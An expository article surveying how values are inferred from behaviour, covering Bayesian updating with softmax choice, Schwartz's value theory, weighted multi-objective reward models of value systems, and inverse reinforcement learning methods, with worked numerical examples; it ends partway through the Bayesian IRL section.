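# Learning human value systems from behaviour: Bayesian, reinforcement-learning and optimal-transport models

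## What it means to infer values from behaviour

Inferring values from behaviour means working out what someone cares about from what they do. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each built their own versions, but in all of them a modeller writes down how people with different values would tend to act, watches what someone does, and reasons back to the values that make those actions likely.

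The simplest case is one person making one choice. She chooses between two ways of allocating coins to herself and a stranger. Option A gives her 4 and the stranger 1, while option B gives her 3 and the stranger 4. She takes B, giving up one coin so that the stranger gets three more, which suggests that the stranger's payoff matters to her. But she might have picked at random, or she might care nothing for the stranger and dislike having more than somebody else. Economists call this set-up a binary dictator game. The stranger has no move to make, which, as Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, removes retaliation, bargaining and reputation from consideration. That leaves how she weighs her own payoff, the stranger's payoff and the gap between them, and several motives are still possible.

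People face this problem whenever they decide whom to trust, help or avoid, and anyone who gets it wrong risks exploitation. According to *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), even infants can tell from watching whether one agent is helping or hindering another that wants to get up a hill. Liu and Spelke (2017) summarise earlier findings that, by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires to other people by assuming that those people planned their actions to get the most out of them. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) treats abilities of this kind as the basis of human cooperation and models how people tell friend from foe after a single observation. Social intelligence here means both inferring what others want and acting well on it, since a con artist can be superb at the inference.

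Machines that work with people need both a forward model, which predicts what a person will do given their beliefs and goals, and an inverse model, which infers those beliefs and goals from what the person did. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, draw this distinction and regard the inverse model as necessary for any agent that is to assist people or coordinate with them. But an inverse model isn't sufficient. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, notes that humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives anyway. Similarly, a system could understand exactly what its designers wanted and have no inclination to do it, unless they had also built it to pursue what they wanted.

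### Choices, preferences, rewards and values

People often use these words interchangeably, which causes much confusion. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example that helps show the difference. Alice has an AI assistant that learns her likes from her choices. Offered ice cream or vegetables, she chooses the vegetables. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

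Alice's choice is the act of taking the vegetables. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list three things the word can mean: a disposition to choose one option, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. The health-minded Alice is disposed to choose vegetables and judges them better, but she likes ice cream more.

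A utility function puts numbers on a ranking, with a higher number for whatever the person ranks higher. It can cover anything, including a whole life story. A reward function is more restricted. It gives a number to each state and action, and the utility of a whole course of events is the sum of those numbers over time:

$$U(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(s_t,a_t)$$

This makes rewards compact, which is why they are useful in practice, but it also means they can miss values that depend on the past. Keeping a promise is good because of something that happened earlier, so a reward function can account for it only if the description of the present state includes the promise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as one reason reward is a poor stand-in for everything people care about.

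Values such as health, honesty, beauty and fairness are the reasons behind the rankings. Each has descriptive content that a bare "better than" lacks. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI agents that operate websites, distinguishes preferences from values in a practical way. An instruction to choose vegan options is a preference, and it maps directly onto something to click. Universalism is a value, so the agent has to work out what it means in each case. In shopping, it might mean buying from a local business, picking the eco-friendly product or choosing whatever will last longest.

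The difference matters most when a new option appears. If an assistant has learned only that Alice ranks vegetables above ice cream, it has very little basis for predicting where she would rank frozen yoghurt. Knowing that she is looking after her health would help it much more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate the options by each value separately, commensurate (combine the verdicts into one ranking), then decide. They add that the middle step can fail. Someone choosing between a democracy where they risk poverty and a secure life without political freedom may rank neither above the other without being indifferent between them. A single utility number cannot represent this attitude. Most models of value inference, including the worked example below, assume that the verdicts can always be combined.

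### The shared tools

The standard model of choices whose consequences unfold over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The modeller treats the agent as looking for a policy with a high total reward or, in Marklund and colleagues' version, a high long-run average reward.

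Suppose, with invented numbers, that ice cream is worth 2 to Alice today, vegetables 0, and good health next week 5. Vegetables lead to good health with probability 0.9, ice cream with probability 0.4. Ice cream then totals 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4 and vegetables total 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so she eats the vegetables, even though only the ice cream rewards her today. These totals are action values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes utility, which describes how an agent values outcomes, from action value, which describes how it evaluates actions given their possible consequences. If Alice came to believe that vegetables did no more for her health than ice cream, their total would fall to 2 and she would choose the ice cream, although what she cares about would not have changed.

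(There is an unfortunate clash of terms here. In reinforcement learning, the "value" of a state means the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. It has nothing to do with values such as honesty.)

People also fail to take the best option some of the time, so a model needs a rule for how often. The usual one is softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing option $c$ is

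$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Where outcomes are uncertain, expected utility takes the place of $U$. At $\beta = 0$ every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the person picks the best option more and more reliably. Some papers, Stanley and colleagues' among them, use a "temperature" instead, which is just $1/\beta$.

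Softmax has some convenient properties. It depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every option's utility changes nothing. The odds between two options also stay the same whatever else is on offer, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. One can justify the rule as the least committal distribution that fits certain facts about behaviour, or as what an agent does when working out the best option takes effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues review these justifications but remain unsatisfied, because softmax treats mistakes as noise and many human mistakes are systematic.

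With only two options, dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns softmax into

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry rule, which is softmax over two options. In machine learning, it is used when a person compares two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, and $U$ is the total reward in each stretch. The learner looks for the reward function under which people's comparisons were most probable, which Marklund and colleagues describe as the common approach.

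The last tool is Bayes's rule, which says how to change one's mind. Start with a probability for each hypothesis about what the person values (the prior). Multiply each by the probability that a person with those values would have made the choice observed (the likelihood). Then rescale so that the results add up to 1. The rescaled numbers are the posterior:

$$P(\text{values}\mid\text{choice})=\frac{P(\text{choice}\mid\text{values})\,P(\text{values})}{\sum_{\text{values}'}P(\text{choice}\mid\text{values}')\,P(\text{values}')}$$

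After the next choice, the posterior serves as the new prior.

### The altruism example

In the earlier example of the woman with the coins, we assume her utility is her own payoff plus $w$ times the stranger's. We also assume $w$ is either 0 (she doesn't care about the stranger) or 1 (she cares about the stranger as much as herself), with equal probability, and we set the rationality parameter to 1.

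If $w = 0$, A is worth 4 to her and B is worth 3, so she chooses B with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^4)$, or 0.27. If $w = 1$, A is worth 4 + 1 = 5 and B is worth 3 + 4 = 7, and the probability of B is 0.88. Seeing her choose B therefore gives

$$P(w=1\mid B)=\frac{0.88\times 0.5}{0.88\times 0.5+0.27\times 0.5}\approx 0.77$$

If she faces the same options again and again chooses B, the same calculation with 0.77 in place of 0.5 gives 0.91.

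| Hypothesis | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of choosing B | Before any choice | After one B | After two Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ | 4 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| $w=1$ | 5 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

If she had chosen A the first time, the probability of $w = 1$ would have dropped to 0.14, a larger change than B produced. A selfish chooser chooses B by mistake fairly often, because it costs her only one coin. Someone with $w = 1$ rarely chooses A, because she values it two points less than B.

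The inference depends heavily on the rationality parameter. A single choice of B would raise the probability of altruism to 0.95 with $\beta = 3$, but only to 0.54 with $\beta = 0.1$, because such erratic choices reveal almost nothing about the chooser's values. An observer therefore cannot infer the woman's values without also assuming something about how reliably she acts on them. The example also allows only altruism or indifference, but someone who cares nothing for the stranger's payoff and dislikes being ahead could make the same choices.

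Estimating $w$ lets the observer predict the woman's choices in other situations. Stanley and colleagues drew each payoff in their games from the numbers 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. The record of her choosing B covers only one of these, but an estimate of $w$ yields a prediction for all 625.

### Where the idea came from

Economics was the first field to infer values from behaviour, through the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Representation theorems gave this doctrine mathematical backing. The most famous, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944, says that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, the person acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function that represents those preferences.

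Cognitive scientists used the same idea to explain how ordinary people understand each other. An onlooker who sees someone walk to a burger joint concludes that the person wants a burger and believes the place is there. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that the onlooker has a model of how a roughly rational agent pursues its goals, and uses it to infer the agent's goals from its actions and to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change. The same researchers later gave the approach its usual name, inverse planning, in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

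In machine learning, the corresponding problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ng and Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what a natural system is optimising. The mathematics is close to that of inverse planning, but Ho and Griffiths note that the two fields prefer different methods. Cognitive scientists favour Bayesian methods with richly structured hypotheses because they want to explain how people infer so much from a few observations and plenty of background knowledge. Engineers tend to have large sets of expert demonstrations and want methods that scale.

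Researchers in AI safety had a different worry, that an agent's goals would conflict with human ones. LessWrong's wiki entry *Value Learning* credits the idea of value learning to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). The paper argues that a reinforcement learning agent maximises its expected rewards, which is a different goal from whatever humans want, so a very capable agent of that kind would often work against them. Dewey proposed leaving the agent uncertain about what to value. It gets a pool of utility functions and a way of telling what counts as evidence for each, and it picks the action with the best expected value over the whole pool.

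The coin example shows how that would go. Suppose an assistant has to choose on the woman's behalf between (self 5, other 1) and (self 3, other 4). If $w = 0$ these are worth 5 and 3 to her; if $w = 1$, 6 and 7. At even odds the expected values are 5.5 and 5, so the assistant takes the selfish split. After seeing her choose B once, it puts 0.77 on altruism, the expected values become about 5.8 and 6.1, and it switches to the generous one. The switch comes as soon as the probability of altruism passes two thirds. (Averaging like this makes sense only because both hypotheses measure utility in units of her own payoff.)

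Soares took up the problem four years later in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. He focused on learning from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and on what those examples leave out. He retells a machine-learning parable about a classifier meant to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to recognise the weather. A set of choices can also lack the variation needed to infer values. If every option the woman faced gave the stranger 2 coins, even a thousand choices would not change the estimate of $w$. Soares wanted a system that could detect such gaps and ask its operators about them, and he listed building one as an open problem.

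## How a value system is represented formally

To infer someone's values, a modeller needs a list of possible values and an account of what it means to hold one more strongly than another. *Basic Human Values*, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, provides both. It describes values as beliefs tied to emotion. They refer to goals that people pursue in many different situations, they serve as standards for judging actions and people, and each person ranks them by importance. Schwartz derives ten values from three universal needs: individuals have to survive, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to last. Conformity, for example, is a value because groups can't hold together if their members act on every impulse that might hurt somebody.

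| Higher-order group | Values in it |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) |
| Conservation | Tradition, conformity, security |
| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement |
| Openness to change | Stimulation (novelty and challenge), self-direction (independent thought and action) |
| Between the last two | Hedonism |

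The ten values form a circle: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and back to universalism. Values are compatible with their neighbours on the circle and conflict with those opposite. For example, someone who seeks success will often gain authority but have less time for people who need help. The structure can be tested by checking how the values correlate with behaviour. If voting for left-wing parties correlates most positively with universalism and most negatively with security, the correlations should fall steadily from universalism to security in both directions around the circle. Schwartz reports support for the structure from samples in 67 nations.

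The circle is also a continuum, so researchers can divide it into as many values as they find useful, and Schwartz later divided it into 19. The formal models below all start from a list of separate values, but a different list could describe the same person equally well.

### How surveys measure values

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares four questionnaires. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate abstract terms such as "equality" from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The three Portrait Values Questionnaires instead describe a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. For instance, an item measuring conformity describes a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone.

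Raw ratings are hard to compare between people because some people rate everything highly. The social-science institute GESIS recommends subtracting each person's average rating across all items. Suppose Ana gives benevolence a 5 and averages 4.5 overall, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3. Ana's centred score is 0.5 and Ben's is 1, so benevolence is more important to Ben relative to his other values, even though he gave it a lower rating than Ana did.

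How well values can be measured depends on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch, in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the newest one, which has 57 items, on 53,472 people. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that it measured all 19 consistently among 9,590 Chinese participants. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey does worse. Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values*, note that early tests had trouble distinguishing its ten values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that cross-country studies could distinguish only seven, and that comparing national averages may not be meaningful even for those.

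Schwartz's questionnaires avoid mentioning any context, because he thinks of basic values as holding across situations. So even if a survey measured values perfectly, we couldn't predict from a high universalism score what someone would do on a car trip, or how many extra minutes she would drive to save a litre of fuel.

### From a label to a ranking

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) define values as abstract concepts that guide behaviour and whose exact meaning varies with context and over time. A machine therefore needs something it can compute for each value in each context. Much of the literature is vaguer. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and concluded that papers define value alignment in diverse and often shallow ways, if they define it at all.

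*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from Osman and d'Inverno's definition and builds a value system in five steps. Its running example is a driver who chooses between two routes and cares about efficiency and sustainability.

1. A value label is just a name, such as "efficiency". On its own it has no measurable meaning.
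2. An alignment function gives that name a meaning in one setting. It assigns a number $\mathcal{A}_v(e)$ to every option $e$, with a higher number for options that promote the value $v$ more. Here the efficiency score is the travel time with a minus sign in front, and the sustainability score is the cost in fuel, also with a minus sign.
3. A grounding is the list of alignment functions, one for each value. It turns each route into a pair of numbers. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre and scores (−1.8, −2.0). Route 2 is a highway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel, and it scores (−2.1, −1.2).
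4. A value system is one agent's ranking of the options by all its values together. Formally it is a weak order: the agent can compare any two options, ties are possible, and the ranking never runs in a circle.
5. An aggregation function $f$ combines the scores into one number per option, so that the numbers reproduce the agent's ranking.

Suppose the driver considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability, so that $f(x,y)=2x+y$. Then

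$$f(\text{route 1})=2(-1.8)+(-2.0)=-5.6$$
$$f(\text{route 2})=2(-2.1)+(-1.2)=-5.4$$

and she takes route 2. Efficiency matters more to her, and route 1 is the more efficient route, but route 2's lead on sustainability (0.8) is large enough to make up for its deficit on efficiency (0.3). She would switch to route 1 only if efficiency had more than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times the weight of sustainability.

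Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights need careful interpretation because they depend on the units of the scores. If we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6, and the same weights now put route 1 ahead even though the routes haven't changed.

| | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (3, 1) | Weights (2, 1), larger fuel unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | −5.6 | −7.4 | −4.6 |
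| Route 2 | −5.4 | −7.5 | −4.8 |
| Choice | Route 2 | Route 1 | Route 1 |

To restore the original ranking, we would have to double the weight on sustainability, which would make the two values look equally important. "Twice as important" therefore describes a rate of exchange, meaning that the driver would accept two more units of fuel cost to save one unit of time. Schwartz's respondents report something quite different when they call a value very important, so a modeller can't simply copy survey scores into the weights.

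Any two functions whose totals rank the options the same way represent the same value system, so weights of (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) are equivalent. Researchers commonly scale the weights to add up to 1.

### Separate values as separate rewards

Most choices unfold over many steps, and for these Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a Markov decision process with several reward functions in place of one. Each state and action gets a vector of rewards, with one component for each value:

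$$\mathbf{R}(s,a)=\big(R_{v_1}(s,a),\dots,R_{v_m}(s,a)\big)$$

In the driving example, the states are road segments and an action is the choice of the next segment. Suppose route 2 has two segments, with invented reward vectors (−0.9, −0.7) and (−1.2, −0.5). Their sum is the route's score vector, (−2.1, −1.2). With weights (2, 1), the segments are worth −2.5 and −2.9 to the driver, for the same total of −5.4 as before.

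The two calculations agree because weighting and adding can happen in either order:

$$\sum_i w_i\sum_t R_{v_i}(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\sum_i w_i\,R_{v_i}(s_t,a_t)$$

The inner sum on the right is an ordinary reward function. The technical reason for using linear weights is that they let a modeller turn a person's value system into a single reward and apply the standard methods for MDPs. Because the components stay separate, the modeller can represent a second driver, who cares only about speed, by keeping the same vector and changing the weights to (1, 0). *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to groups, with one reward vector for everybody and separate weights for each cluster of like-minded people.

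This construction needs three assumptions. First, a course of action's alignment with a value is the sum of its alignment at each step. Second, the agent's value system is a positive linear combination of those alignments. Third, the agent chooses by its values, and other considerations only break ties. The second assumption rules out an agent who opposes a value, since the lowest weight it allows is zero, whereas Schwartz's scale has a −1 for this attitude.

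### Values that may not be traded off

Some people think that no amount of convenience could justify a lie. A linear model can't express this directly, because a large enough gain in convenience will outweigh a lie for any finite weight on honesty.

Several of the systems that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues review rank values in strict priority order instead of weighting them. The agent compares options by its most important value and looks at the next one only if there is a tie. A driver who puts efficiency first takes route 1, however much fuel it burns. With a short list of options, weights can produce the same choices, and for the two routes any ratio above 2.7 to 1 is enough. But if the scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough. A non-linear function wouldn't work either, because no assignment of single numbers can reproduce a strict priority order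 over two continuous scores. The driver would still have a value system in the sense of step 4, but step 5 would be impossible.

Strict priority also has a serious problem, because exact ties are rare and so the values below the first hardly ever count. If safety comes first, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of an accident justifies any delay, and nobody drives like that. I think this is the best argument for weights, since most people who call a value absolute still accept small risks to it.

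A constraint is a compromise between the two. The modeller sets a limit on one score and lets the agent do as well as it can on the others within that limit. Osman and d'Inverno's framework allows outright prohibitions of this sort, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable. In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a norm affects behaviour only because breaking it may lead to a state in which someone detects and punishes the violation. An agent that expects to escape punishment has no reason to comply, unless the act also conflicts with one of its values. Constraints also have drawbacks, since the modeller has to know where the limit lies, and if every option exceeds it, the constraint doesn't help the agent choose.

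### Compromises that no weights select

Now add a third route that scores (−1.95, −1.7). It is faster than route 2 and burns less fuel than route 1, so neither of them beats it on both values. A driver who wants the fastest route with a fuel cost below 1.8 would choose it. Yet no linear weights ever rank it first. Let $r$ be the weight on efficiency divided by the weight on sustainability:

- Route 3 beats route 1 only if its 0.3 advantage on fuel outweighs its 0.15 disadvantage on time, which requires $r<2$.
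- Route 3 beats route 2 only if its 0.15 advantage on time outweighs its 0.5 disadvantage on fuel, which requires $r>3.3$.

No number satisfies both. A learner that assumes linear weights would therefore have to treat this driver's sensible choice as a mistake, even if she made it every day.

The objection is weaker when the driver cares only about long-run totals. If she alternates between routes 1 and 2, her average score is (−1.95, −1.6), which matches route 3 on time and beats it on fuel. The objection is strongest for one-off decisions, where she can't average over several trips.

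A linear total also ignores diminishing returns. Suppose someone has ten free hours and gives time with family a weight of 2 and exercise a weight of 1. The linear total is highest when she spends all ten hours with her family (20, against 18 if she exercises for two of them), but most people would get some exercise. If each activity's score is instead the square root of the hours spent on it, the best split is eight hours with family and two of exercise, which totals about 7.1, against 6.3 for all ten with family.

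The square root can go into the alignment functions, so the weighting stays linear. But in an MDP the alignment functions have to be sums over steps, so the tenth hour of exercise counts as much as the first unless the state includes a running tally of hours. The model also gives everyone the same grounding, so they would all have to tire of exercise at the same rate.

### When people disagree about what fairness means

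Osman and d'Inverno give a real case of people using the same label, "fairness", for different things. They worked on uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers wanted to keep out members who asked for help but never offered any, so they took fairness to mean balanced give and take. A community supporting older people rejected this definition because its older members mostly ask for help and don't volunteer. That community took fairness to mean dividing the work equally among the volunteers.

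Suppose a modeller grounds fairness as equal workload for both communities. The mothers might prefer an arrangement in which everyone gives as much as she takes, even if a few volunteers do most of the work. The model would infer that they place little weight on fairness, although they care about it a great deal and mean something else by it. More data on their choices would only increase the model's confidence in this wrong estimate.

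Osman and d'Inverno's solution is a value taxonomy. "Fairness" is at the top, more specific concepts such as "balanced give and take" are below it, and properties that a computer can check are at the bottom. Each node has an importance between −1 and 1, and a parent's importance is the average of its children's. The community for older people assigns an importance of 0 to the give-and-take properties and 0.9 to equal workload. After seeing the new property, the mothers decide they want some of both.

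To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply how far it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then average. If give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, while equal workload has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, then

$$\frac{1\times0.5+0.5\times0.9}{2}=0.475$$

This is again a linear model, with the properties at the bottom used in place of the values. A taxonomy in this form therefore helps with disagreement about meaning but still has the other problems of weights. For example, a ban on lying would become one more term in the average. Osman and d'Inverno grant that a machine might need only the bottom layer to check behaviour. The upper layers are meant to help people discuss and revise what they mean.

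It is easy to make mistakes when writing these properties as formulas. The paper's formula for balanced give and take requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, which describes the greedy members the mothers wanted to avoid. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but a program would apply the formula as written.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge the fairness example but still assume a shared grounding. They argue that societies agree on the meaning of some values in some settings, such as autonomy and beneficence in medicine, and that a shared grounding makes different people's value systems comparable. Both points seem right, but they support the assumption only where someone has checked that the agreement exists. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also say that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

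### Values as feelings attached to concepts

All of these models describe a person's values from the outside. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, wants a definition that says what values are in the brain, and objects that a utility function treats preferences as a black box. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with two treats or a tray with five, and knew they would get the tray they didn't point to. Three-year-olds often pointed to the tray with five. Their choices suggest that they preferred fewer treats, which is surely false.

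Sotala's alternative draws on "value" in the reinforcement-learning sense of expected future reward. He suggests that the brain groups situations that have led to reward into a concept. The concept takes on a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to value it for its own sake. These feelings depend on context. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes but like them when short of salt, and a person may find a familiar, comfortable route frightening when walking it alone at night.

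A fixed set of weights would miss that last change, unless the grounding included a value such as safety whose score fell after dark. But Sotala's proposal is much further from being usable in a program. It has no formula for combining feelings into a ranking, and he admits that it is too vague to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. He also describes his focus on what people like, rather than what they merely want, as a preliminary conjecture.

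Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that a linear model can represent the outcomes of moral judgement precisely enough for an artificial agent, even though much of that judgement is fast and intuitive. They don't claim that people add up weighted scores in their heads. They also value being able to read from the weights what matters to whom. A neural network could replace the weights and capture more complicated preferences, but it would seriously harm that interpretability. They prefer to let the weights vary with context under explicit conditions, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. This would deal with the frightening route at night, but not with the third route, which no weights select in any single context. They have tested a similar framework on real data for one-off choices, but have tested sequences of decisions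 only in simulations, so whether the hypothesis holds for people is still open.

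## Learning a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the rest of the MDP is known. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function written by a programmer and finds a policy that earns high reward. For example, Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest using recorded trajectories of cars at motorway entry ramps to learn how much a typical driver there cares about safety and speed.

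In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) name the two uses Ng and Russell gave for inverse reinforcement learning. The first is reward learning, where we want to know the reward function itself, and the second is apprenticeship learning, where we only want a machine that performs as well as the expert. A poker program could use reward learning to find out which hands an opponent overvalues. Copying the expert's actions is not enough even for an apprentice, because copying fails when circumstances change. If the city closes a road, a record of a driver's past turns is of little use, but her weights on time and fuel still rank the remaining routes. Learning someone's values is reward learning, the harder of the two problems.

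### Making the behaviour optimal

Most IRL methods discount future rewards, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one received now, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose Maya is walking home. At a junction she can cut through a park and be home in two steps, or keep to the street and take three. Arriving home is worth $h$ to her, walking through the park is worth $r$, and the street is worth nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$,

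$$Q^*(\text{park})=r+0.9h,\qquad Q^*(\text{street})=0.81h$$

She always takes the street. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell ask which rewards would make such behaviour optimal. Here, any park reward $r$ and home reward $h$ with $r\le -0.09h$ would. If home is worth 10, the park must be worth −0.9 or less.

The general condition has the same form. Label the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ in every state, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $R$ be the list of state rewards. The behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

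$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the total discounted reward from each state if the agent behaves like the expert. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where $a$ leads. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the condition and show that the current state's reward drops out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

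A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, so Ng and Russell need a way to choose among the rewards that fit. They prefer rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalise large rewards:

$$\max_R\ \sum_s\min_{a\ne a_1}\big[Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a)\big]-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|$$

subject to the condition above and a cap on the size of any reward. For Maya, with $h$ fixed at 10, the margin is $-0.9-r$. Lowering $r$ by one adds 1 to the margin and $\lambda$ to the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the method makes the park as bad as the cap allows. If it is above 1, the method stops at −0.9, where she is indifferent. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the estimate reflects the modeller's choice of $\lambda$ more than anything she did.

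The method also assumes that Maya never makes mistakes. If she cuts through the park even once, both actions must be optimal, which leaves −0.9 as the only possible value of $r$.

### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to find the true reward. They assume that it is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. The features do the job of a grounding, and the weights do the job of a value system. Each policy $\pi$ then has a list of feature expectations, the discounted total of each feature that it produces on average:

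$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

The expected reward of a policy is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations $\mu$ earn the same expected reward whatever the weights $w$ are. An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore does as well as the expert, even if the weights are unknown.

The driver from the last section has two routes, which score (−1.8, −2.0) and (−2.1, −1.2) on efficiency and sustainability. If she takes route 2 on seven trips out of ten, her average is (−2.01, −1.44). An apprentice with the same average gets the same weighted score as she does, which is −5.46 if the driver's weights are (2, 1) and −6.33 if they are (1, 3).

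To find such an apprentice, Abbeel and Ng start with any policy and repeat two steps. They look for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin,

$$\max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \min_j\ w\cdot(\mu_{\text{expert}}-\mu_j)$$

and then solve the MDP for those weights and add the resulting policy to the list. When the margin is close to zero, some mixture of the policies on the list nearly matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes a small number of rounds and that the apprentice performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. That is a fine bargain for someone building a self-parking car. It is a poor one for someone who wants to know what the driver cares about, or who needs the apprentice to work on a different road network.

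### Choosing among the policies that match

Many patterns of behaviour can have the same feature expectations. Suppose another driver has three routes that burn 1, 2 and 3 litres, and uses 11 litres over seven trips. She might have taken the first route three times and the second route four times, or the first route five times and the third route twice.

Ziebart and co-authors proposed in 2008 to choose the distribution over trajectories (whole courses of states and actions) that matches the features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. Entropy measures the spread. If $f(\tau)$ is the feature total of trajectory $\tau$ and $\bar f$ is the average observed, the problem is

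$$\max_p\ -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\tau p(\tau)f(\tau)=\bar f$$

When actions have certain outcomes, the solution is

$$p(\tau)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}e^{w\cdot f(\tau')}}$$

or, as Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) put it in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its return. This is softmax choice applied to whole trajectories. For the driver it gives the three routes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each extra litre halves the probability, which corresponds to a weight of −0.69 per litre.

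The learner finds the weight by trial and correction. At a weight of 0, the three routes are equally likely and the model predicts 2 litres per trip. The driver averages 1.57, so the learner lowers the weight and predicts again, repeating until the prediction matches the driver's average. In a large MDP, every prediction requires computing a new policy.

### A probability for every reward function

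All three methods return a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir instead apply Bayes's rule to the reward function itself. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and follows a fixed policy, so that each observed choice counts as separate evidence. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations $D$, consisting of states $s_i$ and the actions $a_i$ taken in them, is a product of softmax terms:

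$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a';R)}}$$

and the posterior is

$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{\int P(D\mid R')\,P(R')\,dR'}$$

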